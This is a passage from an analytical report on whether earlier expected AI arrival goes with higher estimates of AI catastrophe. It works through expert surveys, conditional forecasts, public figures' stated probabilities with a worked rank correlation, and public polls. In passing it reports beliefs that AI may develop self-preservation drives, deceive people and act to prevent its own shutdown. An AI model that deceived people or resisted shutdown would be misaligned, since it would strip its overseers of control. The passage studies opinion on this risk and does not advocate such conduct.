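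That may not hold outside this small group. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were about as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but they expected it to change the world far more slowly.

### Field's survey of beliefs about AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports the most detailed published correlations involving views on alignment. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists.

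Survey respondents fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who were confident that alignment is easy, or at least that failures are easy to fix, therefore tended to be less concerned about catastrophe.

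The clusters are less striking than they appear. Field built his diagram from the statements with the strongest correlations and drew only links of at least 0.25. The statements within each cluster are also closely related in meaning. Someone who thinks an off switch will always work has an obvious reason to consider the risks overstated, even if there is no general factor of doom. A less closely related belief, that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake, hardly correlated with the rest.

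The diagram also includes "timelines", but these are when people want AGI, not when they expect it. Field asked when we should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible", and people who wanted it sooner worried less. This is unsurprising, since people who think a technology is safe have less reason to delay it. If the answers were forecasts, the correlation would be the reverse of the one at the Summit.

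The item closest to a forecast is the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", with which 42% of respondents agreed. According to Field, it correlates highly with other beliefs. But the statement covers both when AGI will arrive and whether to worry about it, so someone who expects AGI in 2080 and is already worried would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI in 2028.

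Field also asked the experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety research. Of those surveyed, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and 23% knew scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) at that level. The shares were 21% for instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation) and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal to give AI the goals people would have if they were wiser and better informed). The paper's abstract says 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the experts look less informed than they were.

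Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). If all 111 respondents answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval is −0.40 to −0.05. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. The cause could equally run the other way, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Much of the correlation could also come from the AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that funded his survey. Judging by the published averages, only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, but their average agreement that risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, against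 about 3.3 for academics and industry professionals. If they were also one and a half standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, these group differences alone would produce an r of about −0.17.

In a small experiment within the survey, each participant read one of four short texts (three warnings about dangerous technology and an ordinary news article about AI), then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. The experiment gives no sign that exposure to the arguments is enough to change people's minds. It doesn't refute Field's explanation, though, because a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing the subject.

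## How forecasters change their risk estimates if AI comes sooner

The correlation at the Summit on Existential Security compares different people. Researchers can also ask the same person to estimate the risk if AI progress is fast and if it is slow. General pessimism or a habit of giving large numbers for unlikely events would affect both answers, so neither alone explains a difference between them. In the surveys that have tried this, typical estimates were higher for faster or earlier AI, often several times higher.

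A weakness of this method is that someone who sees both questions together can guess that the researchers expect different answers. Giving each question to a random half of the group would avoid this, but it would bring back the noise from differences between people.

### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

The largest such comparison comes from LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the US public also take part. Wave 9, a round of questions about major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

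Panelists considered two scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. Neither describes how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the more concrete 2025 version, slow progress included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but that rarely solved difficult problems in new ways. Rapid progress meant AI that outcompeted any human software engineer and did years of research in days or weeks.

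The catastrophe is defined much as in the XPT, as AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table combines the conditional medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published after the survey with the unconditional medians from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
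|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is about twelvefold, but that ratio is sensitive to small changes in the slow-scenario estimate, which is only 0.08%. If the median expert had answered 0.1%, the ratio would be ten.

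It makes sense that the ratio is larger for 2030, because AI that is still only an assistant at the end of that year will have had little opportunity to kill hundreds of millions of people, but it could become much more capable by 2050. It is more surprising that the ratio doesn't keep falling. The gap between the two scenarios grows from four percentage points in 2050 to eight in 2100, whereas seventy more years of development should narrow it if slow progress only postponed the danger. The experts seem to think either that slow progress leaves the world permanently safer or that AI which is still limited in 2030 may not become very dangerous this century.

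The fivefold figure is a ratio of two medians, so it loses much of the benefit of asking each person twice. If three panelists answered 0.1%, 2% and 20% for slow progress, and 10%, 2% and 20% for rapid progress, the median would rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%, even though only the first panelist changed their answer. The median of the individual panelists' ratios would be more informative.

The institute divided each expert's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 30% assuming slow progress and 67% assuming rapid progress, so the increase in risk seems to be specific to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause, compared with 5% and 10% without any assumption about progress. Subtracting medians is a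 rough method, but it leaves about 5% for other causes in both cases. If the word "rapid" had simply made panelists more pessimistic in general, their estimates of the risk from other causes should have risen too.

Panelists differed in how they divided the causes of catastrophe. Some who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were also substantial. The first group might count a pandemic caused by terrorists who had used a chatbot as an AI catastrophe, while the second might not.

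In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

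The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for an AI catastrophe, which would be a much larger event. In the XPT, the superforecasters were far less worried than the experts about AI killing large parts of humanity, but their estimate for this smaller event is slightly higher, so they don't seem to doubt that AI will do serious harm.

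### AGI by 2070 in the XPT

The survey that followed the XPT included conditional questions about extinction, but the XPT did not. Hadshar compares the survey answers of 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts with the same people's XPT forecasts. "Transformative AI" here means that world output in some year exceeds the previous record by more than 15%.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
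|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Superforecasters more than quadrupled their risk estimate when told to assume either AGI or transformative AI. The experts tripled theirs for AGI but raised it by only half for transformative AI. The smaller increase may be because, as some participants said in the later adversarial collaboration, only well-controlled AI could make the economy grow so fast.

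There are two problems with taking the fourfold rise as evidence that superforecasters think early AGI is especially dangerous.

The first is that the wording changed. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, while the later survey asked for "the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause. In the tournament, the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, the same figures the two groups later gave assuming AGI. The tournament medians cover all participants, not only those who answered the later survey, and many people probably took the later question to be about AI anyway. Still, the change of wording alone could account for much of the increase.

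The other problem is that the comparison is between estimates that assume AGI by 2070 and estimates that assume nothing about when it arrives, which include the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The superforecasters put only a 13% chance on AGI by 2070 and the experts 20%. If all the risk before 2100 came from AGI built by 2070, assuming AGI by 2070 would multiply a superforecaster's risk estimate by 7.7 (1 divided by 0.13) and an expert's by 5. The actual increases were smaller, so forecasters could have made them without believing that AGI in 2040 is more dangerous than AGI in 2070.

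Some of the tournament's teams argued that speed matters because safety research was falling behind AI development, a sudden jump in ability would leave few attempts at getting alignment right, and people would struggle to stay in control. On the other side, teams pointed out that AI safety is a growing field and that AI systems may help with safety research.

### The same AGI at different dates

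Lifland's 2022 poll comes closest to isolating timing. Voters always assumed that AGI would arrive, and only the period of its arrival changed. The question had no deadline for catastrophe, so late AGI had as much time to do harm as early AGI. The median risk estimate still fell with each later period.

The votes are public, so each person's estimates can be compared across periods. Thirty-seven people gave a risk both for AGI in 2025 to 2030 and for AGI in 2040 to 2060 (two of them voted twice and are counted once). Of these, 35 gave a lower risk for the later period, one gave the same risk and one gave a higher one. The median person's risk was 1.6 times as high for the earlier period as for the later one.

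That is much less than LEAP's fivefold increase. This could be partly because many voters couldn't raise their estimates much, since someone who answers 60% for late AGI can't multiply it by five. But six people put the risk from AGI in 2025 to 2030 at 15% or less, so they could have answered much higher, and their median ratio was only 1.5.

The voters were users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum who chose to answer, and most were very worried about AI. Lifland also didn't define AGI, as one commenter noted. The poll is therefore weak evidence about how much timing matters to forecasters in general, but nearly all of these voters thought earlier AGI was more dangerous.

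### What "rapid" changes besides the date

LEAP's scenarios differ in what AI can do at the end of 2030. A panelist who thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives should still give a higher risk for the rapid scenario, because more capable AI has more time to cause a catastrophe before the forecast deadline. A higher estimate therefore doesn't show whether the panelist thinks an early arrival is more dangerous in itself.

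Assumptions about AI capability can change risk estimates substantially even when the date is fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It rose to 1.5%, also a fivefold increase, when they assumed that language models had reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

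Forecasters also expect more capable AI to bring larger benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in LEAP's next wave, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. Panelists seem to have assumed that rapid progress means more powerful technology, with larger benefits and larger dangers.

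A forecaster's answer to a conditional question also reflects whatever else they infer from the condition. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) illustrates this with an election example. Asked in 2025 whether the economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won in 2026, a forecaster could reasonably say yes, because a bad economy would help the Democrats win and might then continue. That answer wouldn't show that voting for Democrats harms the economy.

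If AI progress turns out to be rapid, companies have probably been racing and governments probably haven't stopped them, and either could be dangerous at any speed. As early as 2025, some people thought AI had already reached LEAP's slow scenario. To picture that scenario, anyone who still thought so in mid-2026 had to imagine more than four years of almost no progress, perhaps because of a technical barrier, a collapse in investment or an effective ban. A ban would suggest that governments can control AI, which is a reason for optimism that has little to do with when AI arrives. In his answers to Lifland's poll, however, Kokotajlo associated late AGI with strange and dangerous events.

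Forecasters could reduce this problem by stating more of their assumptions, for instance by giving the risk under rapid progress with and without strict regulation. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through, though Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do it.

AI models already make simpler conditional forecasts. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had four leading models predict the highest score any AI would reach on a broad capability index six months later. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This increase is smaller than the one between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, as expected, because a somewhat higher score is a much smaller change. It also deserves less trust than the models'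 ordinary forecasts, because Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on other questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

### Why a large effect can leave a weak correlation

Lifland's own answers show how little a person's timeline can matter to their overall risk. He gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2025, 8% in 2025 to 2030, 28% in the 2030s, 25% in 2040 to 2060 and 38% after 2060. Multiplying each figure by his risk for that period and adding the results gives an overall risk of about 50%. With the same risk for each period, his overall risk would have been 60% if he had been certain that AGI would arrive in 2025 to 2030, and 45% if he had been certain that it would arrive after 2060. By comparison, other voters' estimates of the risk if AGI arrives in 2025 to 2030 ranged from 3% to 99%.

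The same holds for a fivefold effect. Suppose every forecaster thinks rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress does, and there are only these two possibilities. Each person's overall risk is then

overall risk = s × (1 + 4p)

where s is their risk under slow progress and p is their probability of rapid progress. Take two people with the same s, one with a p of 10% and the other with a p of 70%. The second reports a risk 2.7 times as high as the first, which is a considerable difference. But in the XPT, the middle 90% of estimates for AI extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of nearly 400,000.

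If values of p are spread evenly between 10% and 70%, are unrelated to s, and overall risk varies as widely as it did in the XPT, the correlation between p and the logarithm of risk is only about 0.07. It rises to about 0.3 in a group whose risk estimates vary as little as those at the Summit, where the middle half ran from 14% to 50%. This is close in strength to the Summit's published correlation of −0.25, which has the opposite sign because a high p means an early date. A shared belief that faster AI is more dangerous would therefore be enough to produce a correlation of roughly the published size. The Summit's correlation may not have arisen in this way, since its risk question covered every cause and its attendees may have differed less about rapid progress.

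The correlation could also be zero or have the opposite sign. If the people most confident of rapid progress also trust the technology most, they will have a high p and a low s, and the two will partly or fully cancel out.

LEAP's data could show which of these is true of its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute collected AGI dates in Wave 8, the wave before the risk questions, so it could match each expert's date with their unconditional risk estimate. If 200 experts answered both waves, a correlation of about 0.14 in either direction would put zero outside the 95% interval. The institute doesn't seem to have published this correlation.

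## Public figures' stated doom probabilities and AGI dates

The forecasts most people have heard come from well-known individuals in interviews, podcasts and posts. Several lists collect these statements, but nearly all cover only doom probabilities or only AGI dates. Together with recent news reports, the lists provide both figures for eight prominent people. Those with earlier dates tend to give higher risks (a rank correlation of −0.40), but the correlation weakens to −0.09 without the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

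### Lists of doom probabilities

Wikipedia's article on P(doom) has the longest list of public figures' estimates. In November 2026 it listed 39 people, including AI researchers, company founders, two technology journalists, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission and a live streamer. Only five of the entries date from 2026, while 14 date from 2024 or earlier and nine have no date.

Some entries are older than their listed dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate of 5% to 50% in 2011, but the encyclopedia dates it to May 2025, and Improve the News' *Shane Legg* presents the same range as a claim from January 2025. Alexander Kruel, who was interviewing experts about AI risk, had asked him how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that he didn't know, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

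The encyclopedia also lists a range of 10% to 90% for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had written only that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether an AI takeover would happen, meaning odds under 10% or over 90%. He was rejecting near-certainty rather than giving an estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) took values for twelve people from the same kind of list and put Karnofsky at 50%.

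PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. The list ranks estimates from highest to lowest, includes Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to the chest for comparison, and ends with an appeal to join the group. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon. The list still describes Lina Khan as head of the FTC and LeCun as working at Meta, though both have left, so some of it is probably well out of date.

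Two other lists are stricter. Globaia's *How It Could Go* leaves out every figure its compilers couldn't trace to the person's own words. It also separates four questions that people answer as if they were one: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. AI Impacts records the year and exact outcome of each estimate. Its list has two 2020 entries for Toby Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity losing control of its future if something more intelligent is created this century.

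### Lists of AGI dates

*Timeline*, a personal list last updated in June 2026, covers about fifteen people, along with surveys and forecasting sites. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) gives seven dates, but often cites only "interviews" or "various statements". For Elon Musk, the first list gives the end of 2026 and the second gives 2029. *AGI/Singularity* (Dilmegani) advertises an analysis of 10,000 predictions, but only 18 AI researchers contribute individual ones, and the rest come mainly from surveys and forecasting communities.

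AGI forecasts also go out of date quickly. In March 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI in five to ten years, so El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list him at 2030 to 2035. By June 2026 he expected it in three to five years, and by October in two to three, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His definition of AGI is human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

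In these lists, Hassabis says only that the risk is more than zero, so he can't be ranked against other people. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, but the lists have no doom probability for him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, puts the risk above 95%, but neither date list has a date for him. Christiano puts the risk at about 50%, but the lists have no recent date for him.

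*A richly interactive AGI alignment chart* placed people by their answers to "AGI when?" and "AGI safe?". Some of the positions were the author's own "crude guestimates", so a correlation calculated from the chart would partly reflect the author's assumptions about which views go together.

### Eight people with both figures

The risk estimates below come from the speakers' own interviews and posts. The AGI dates are less well sourced. Those for Musk, LeCun, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, come from *Timeline*, and Amodei's is his company's official forecast. Kokotajlo's comes from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, and Legg's from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The most weakly sourced date is that of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.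 El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report it without saying where he gave it.

| Person | Expected arrival | Date stated | Risk | Risk stated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AGI by end of 2026 | By June 2026 | 10–20% | 2024 | AI destroys humanity |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | 2025 | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Critch | AGI 45% likely by end of 2026 | By June 2026 | 85% | 2024 | Doom, in a debate about extinction |
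| Legg | Minimal AGI 65% likely before 2028 | 2026 | 5–50% | 2011 | Extinction soon after human-level AI, if badly made |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder in 2028 | 2026 | 70–80% | 2025 | Doom, undefined in the lists |
| Hinton | AGI in 2028–2030 | 2025 | 10–20% | 2024 | Doom, undefined in the lists |
| Bengio | Human-level AI 50% likely within ten years | 2023 | 20% | 2023 | "Catastrophic" |
| LeCun | AGI at least ten years away, probably much more | By June 2026 | Under 0.01% | 2024 | AI wipes out humanity |

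Critch and Kokotajlo combine early AGI dates with high risk estimates, while LeCun combines a late date with an estimate near zero. Musk is the clearest exception to this pattern of earlier dates going with higher risk. He gives the earliest date in the table but one of its lower risk estimates, 10% to 20%.

Nobody in the table combines a late date with high risk, but Lifland did in 2022. The probabilities he gave in his poll implied a median date of around 2050, and he put the overall risk at about 50%. The AI Futures Project, where he and Kokotajlo work, now forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Pairing that date with his 2022 risk estimate would make a counterexample to the link between early dates and high risk look like support for it.

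### Working out the rank correlation

The first step is to rank the dates from earliest to latest and the risks from lowest to highest, using the midpoint where someone gave a range. Amodei, Critch and Legg all have dates of roughly 2027, so they share ranks 2 to 4 and each gets the average, 3. Musk and Hinton tie on risk, so each gets a rank of 2.5.

With eight people, the average rank is 4.5. Subtracting 4.5 from both of a person's ranks and multiplying the results gives that person's product. Musk's is (1 − 4.5) × (2.5 − 4.5) = +7.

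| Person | Date rank | Risk used | Risk rank | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 1 | 15% | 2.5 | +7.00 |
| Amodei | 3 | 25% | 5 | −0.75 |
| Critch | 3 | 85% | 8 | −5.25 |
| Legg | 3 | 27.5% | 6 | −2.25 |
| Kokotajlo | 5 | 75% | 7 | +1.25 |
| Hinton | 6 | 15% | 2.5 | −3.00 |
| Bengio | 7 | 20% | 4 | −1.25 |
| LeCun | 8 | Under 0.01% | 1 | −12.25 |

The products add up to −16.5. The squared distances from 4.5 add up to 40 for the date ranks and 41.5 for the risk ranks, so the rank correlation is

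−16.5 / √(40 × 41.5) = −0.40

LeCun alone contributes about three quarters of the total. Without him, the other seven have an average rank of 4, their products add up to −2.5, and the correlation is

−2.5 / √(26 × 27.5) = −0.09

Other reasonable changes shift the result just as much. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Hinton's own reasoning puts the risk above 50%, but he lowers his estimate to 10% to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

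| Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.40 |
| Leave out LeCun | −0.09 |
| Leave out Musk | −0.78 |
| Leave out Hinton, whose date is the least secure | −0.26 |
| Use 2029 as Musk's date | −0.80 |
| Use just over 50% as Hinton's risk | −0.22 |
| Use full AGI for Legg's date | −0.35 |

Adding Yudkowsky would make the correlation −0.59 if he had the earliest date of the nine and +0.03 if he had the latest. Even if the other eight were a random sample of experts, Fisher's formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.86 to +0.42.

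### Why the eight can't stand for experts at large

Public figures with stated doom probabilities aren't a random sample, because people become quotable partly by holding strong views. In the encyclopedia's list, 13 of the 39 people (33%) put the risk at 50% or more. In the 2022 ESPAI survey, only 9% of machine learning researchers put the probability of extremely bad outcomes that high. The two groups answered different questions, but wording is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

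People who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to give a number. *Timelines to Transformative AI* started with well-known people and searched for a recent date from each, but many had never given one. A commenter added that effective altruists and rationalists are much more likely than sceptics to make numerical predictions. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* took its range from a search of 392 podcast episodes, and a reply pointed out that this range left out low estimates and people who give no number.

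This affects the correlation as well as the averages. A researcher who gave ESPAI's 2023 median answers for both HLMI and an extremely bad outcome would combine a late date with fairly low risk, but would not appear on a list of famous forecasts. LeCun is the only person in the table with that combination, which is why leaving him out matters so much.

Estimates also differ because "doom" can mean different things. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at only about 20%. Someone compiling doom estimates could fairly use either figure. Changes in a person's estimates over time can be misleading for the same reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's estimate was 2% in a list from the SSC Podcast (2023) and 5% to 50% in October 2026, but the later figure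 covers every way humans might doom themselves with AI playing a causal role. The increase may reflect greater worry or a broader question.

AGI dates are also hard to compare because there is no shared definition of AGI. Kokotajlo's automated coder would presumably arrive before the AI that LeCun has in mind. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

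A person's AGI date and risk estimate can also have been stated years apart. Legg gave his fifteen years apart, although his date has hardly changed. According to TIME, he settled on 2028 more than two decades ago, after reading a book by Kurzweil. Kokotajlo's dates have changed more. He gave his risk estimate of 70% to 80% in April 2025, just after publishing a scenario in which AI takes off in 2027. By January 2026, he and his colleagues had moved autonomous AI research to the early 2030s and superintelligence to about 2034, as eWeek reports in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). Three months later, his date for an automated coder was 2028. The lists don't show whether his risk estimate also changed.

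In 2023, Bengio used his AI timeline to calculate his probability of doom. He combined a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade with a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity at scale. Those two inputs alone give just over 25%, close to his final estimate of 20%. If he had been certain of human-level AI within the decade, the same method would have roughly doubled the risk. Because the estimate depends on when human-level AI arrives, it may no longer hold if his timeline has changed.

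Some speakers also stand to gain from what they say. SFU's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks the people who build or fund the AI systems. Musk, Amodei and Legg hold senior positions at companies that build frontier AI. Their dates are among the four earliest in the table, and the midpoints of their risk estimates are between 15% and 28%. Critch and Kokotajlo, who also give early dates but don't lead such companies, are at 85% and 75%. An executive who needs investors has a reason to promise powerful AI soon without saying it will probably end in disaster, while a campaigner has a reason to stress both urgency and danger. But sincere beliefs could produce the same split, since people who think AI will probably end in disaster have less reason to build it.

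Having a stake in early AGI dates doesn't make a forecast wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, while AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected too little. There is no comparable check on anyone's probability of doom.

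Kruel's interviews avoid some of these problems because he asked each expert for a date and a risk on the same occasion. He had no formal method for choosing experts and wrote to anyone who seemed eminent, turned up in searches or was recommended. He posted every answer he had permission to publish. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts from 2011 and 2012. Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median date for human-level AI was 2035. Most respondents seem to have thought it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction. Matching each person's two answers would give a more trustworthy correlation than the eight public figures do, but it would describe opinion a decade before ChatGPT.

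## Public opinion: expected arrival and worry about extinction

At least four surveys of the public have asked each respondent about both the arrival of advanced AI and the danger of extinction. As with most of the expert surveys, nobody seems to have published the correlation between the two answers, only separate totals and comparisons between groups. In several of these comparisons, people who expect more of AI see greater danger in it, but also greater benefits.

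### Surveys that asked both questions

The oldest results are in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a 2018 survey of US adults. Respondents estimated the probability that within 10, 20 and 50 years machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They also rated the long-run outcome they would expect from such machines on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

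In 2023 the Sentience Institute ran a one-off supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Respondents guessed the number of years until the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). For the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked students whether they agreed with one statement about timing and another about extinction.

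The most recent of the four is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for an organisation that wants stricter limits on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the dates from that poll.

| Survey | People | Arrival | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2018 | 2,000 | Median 54% chance by 2028 | 12% expect an extremely bad outcome, possibly extinction |
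| US adults, 2023 (AIMS) | 1,099 | Median 2 years to AGI, 5 to human-level AI, 5 to superintelligence | 51.5% concerned about extinction, 47.9% agree it is likely |
| Harvard students, 2024 | 273 | About 40% expect AI to beat humans at almost everything within 30 years | About 40% call extinction risk a global priority |
| US adults, 2025 | 2,000 | 49% expect expert-level AI within 2 years, 49% superhuman AI within 5 | 66% call possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI |

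The 12% in the first row is the share of people who chose the worst outcome, not an average probability. GovAI reported a correlation of 0.69 between the outcome people expected and their support for developing the technology, but didn't report one between the outcome and the arrival date they expected. The missing correlation would be useful because GovAI's outcome question, like ESPAI's, has no built-in link between dates and risk.

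The AIMS supplement is the most useful of the four because it covered worry and likelihood separately. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the medians and the two extinction figures. The 47.9% figure excludes people who had no opinion and includes those who only "somewhat" agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

Pauketat and colleagues correlated many of the attitudes in the survey, but the attitudes they list don't include any of the three dates. People who saw more existential risk also wanted more caution and trusted AI less. One of the paper's headings pairs "Short Timelines" with "Strong Perceptions of AI Risk", but this describes the sample as a whole, not a link between individual answers. Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, later used the same data to predict support for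 AI policies from trust and perceived risk, again without the dates.

The data are public, and a sample of 1,099 people is large enough to distinguish a correlation of about 0.06 from zero. Anyone calculating the actual correlation would face three difficulties. First, the researchers deliberately left the terms undefined, and many people apparently took "general" intelligence to mean something short of human level, since the median date for AGI was three years earlier than for human-level AI. Second, the published medians leave out people who answered "never", but a correlation should include them because they may be among the least worried. Third, the risk questions came before the date questions, so some people who had just agreed that AI is likely to cause extinction may have named an early year to be consistent.

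The Harvard totals don't show whether the students who expect AI to surpass humans within 30 years are also the ones who call extinction risk a priority. Hirabayashi and colleagues found that the 98 students who had taken an AI class agreed more with both statements (p = 0.024 for timing and 0.005 for extinction). But this difference adds little to the correlation across individuals. If agreement with each statement were 15 percentage points higher among those 98 students, that alone would produce an r of about 0.02.

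### Knowledge of AI

Bryson Gillette doesn't seem to have published risk answers broken down by expected arrival date. It did group respondents by how accurately they judged what AI can already do, and reported whether each group thought superhuman AI would be developed or prevented.

| Knowledge score | Share of sample | Superhuman AI will be developed | Possible extinction is a good reason not to build it | Solving major scientific problems is a good reason to build it |
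|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| Moderate | 61% | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| Low | 15% | 54% | 48% | 59% |

The groups that most often expect superhuman AI also take extinction most seriously. Disengagement may explain part of this, since people with low scores were less likely to call anything a good reason, for or against. It can't explain all of it, because the high- and low-scoring groups differ by 31 percentage points on extinction and only 10 on scientific progress.

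A bigger problem is that the pollsters' measure of knowledge counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who believes both has reason to worry, so the score partly measures the attitude it is supposed to explain. The pattern differs when people rate their own knowledge. Of those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 59% thought superhuman AI would be developed, compared with 70% of those who claimed only a basic understanding.

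The poll also included a question about takeoff, a topic the public is rarely asked about. Respondents were less sure that expert-level AI would lead to superhuman AI than that advanced AI without safeguards would cause significant harm. This was despite the survey's description of superhuman AI, which stated that many researchers think the transition could take only months or weeks.

### Worry and probability

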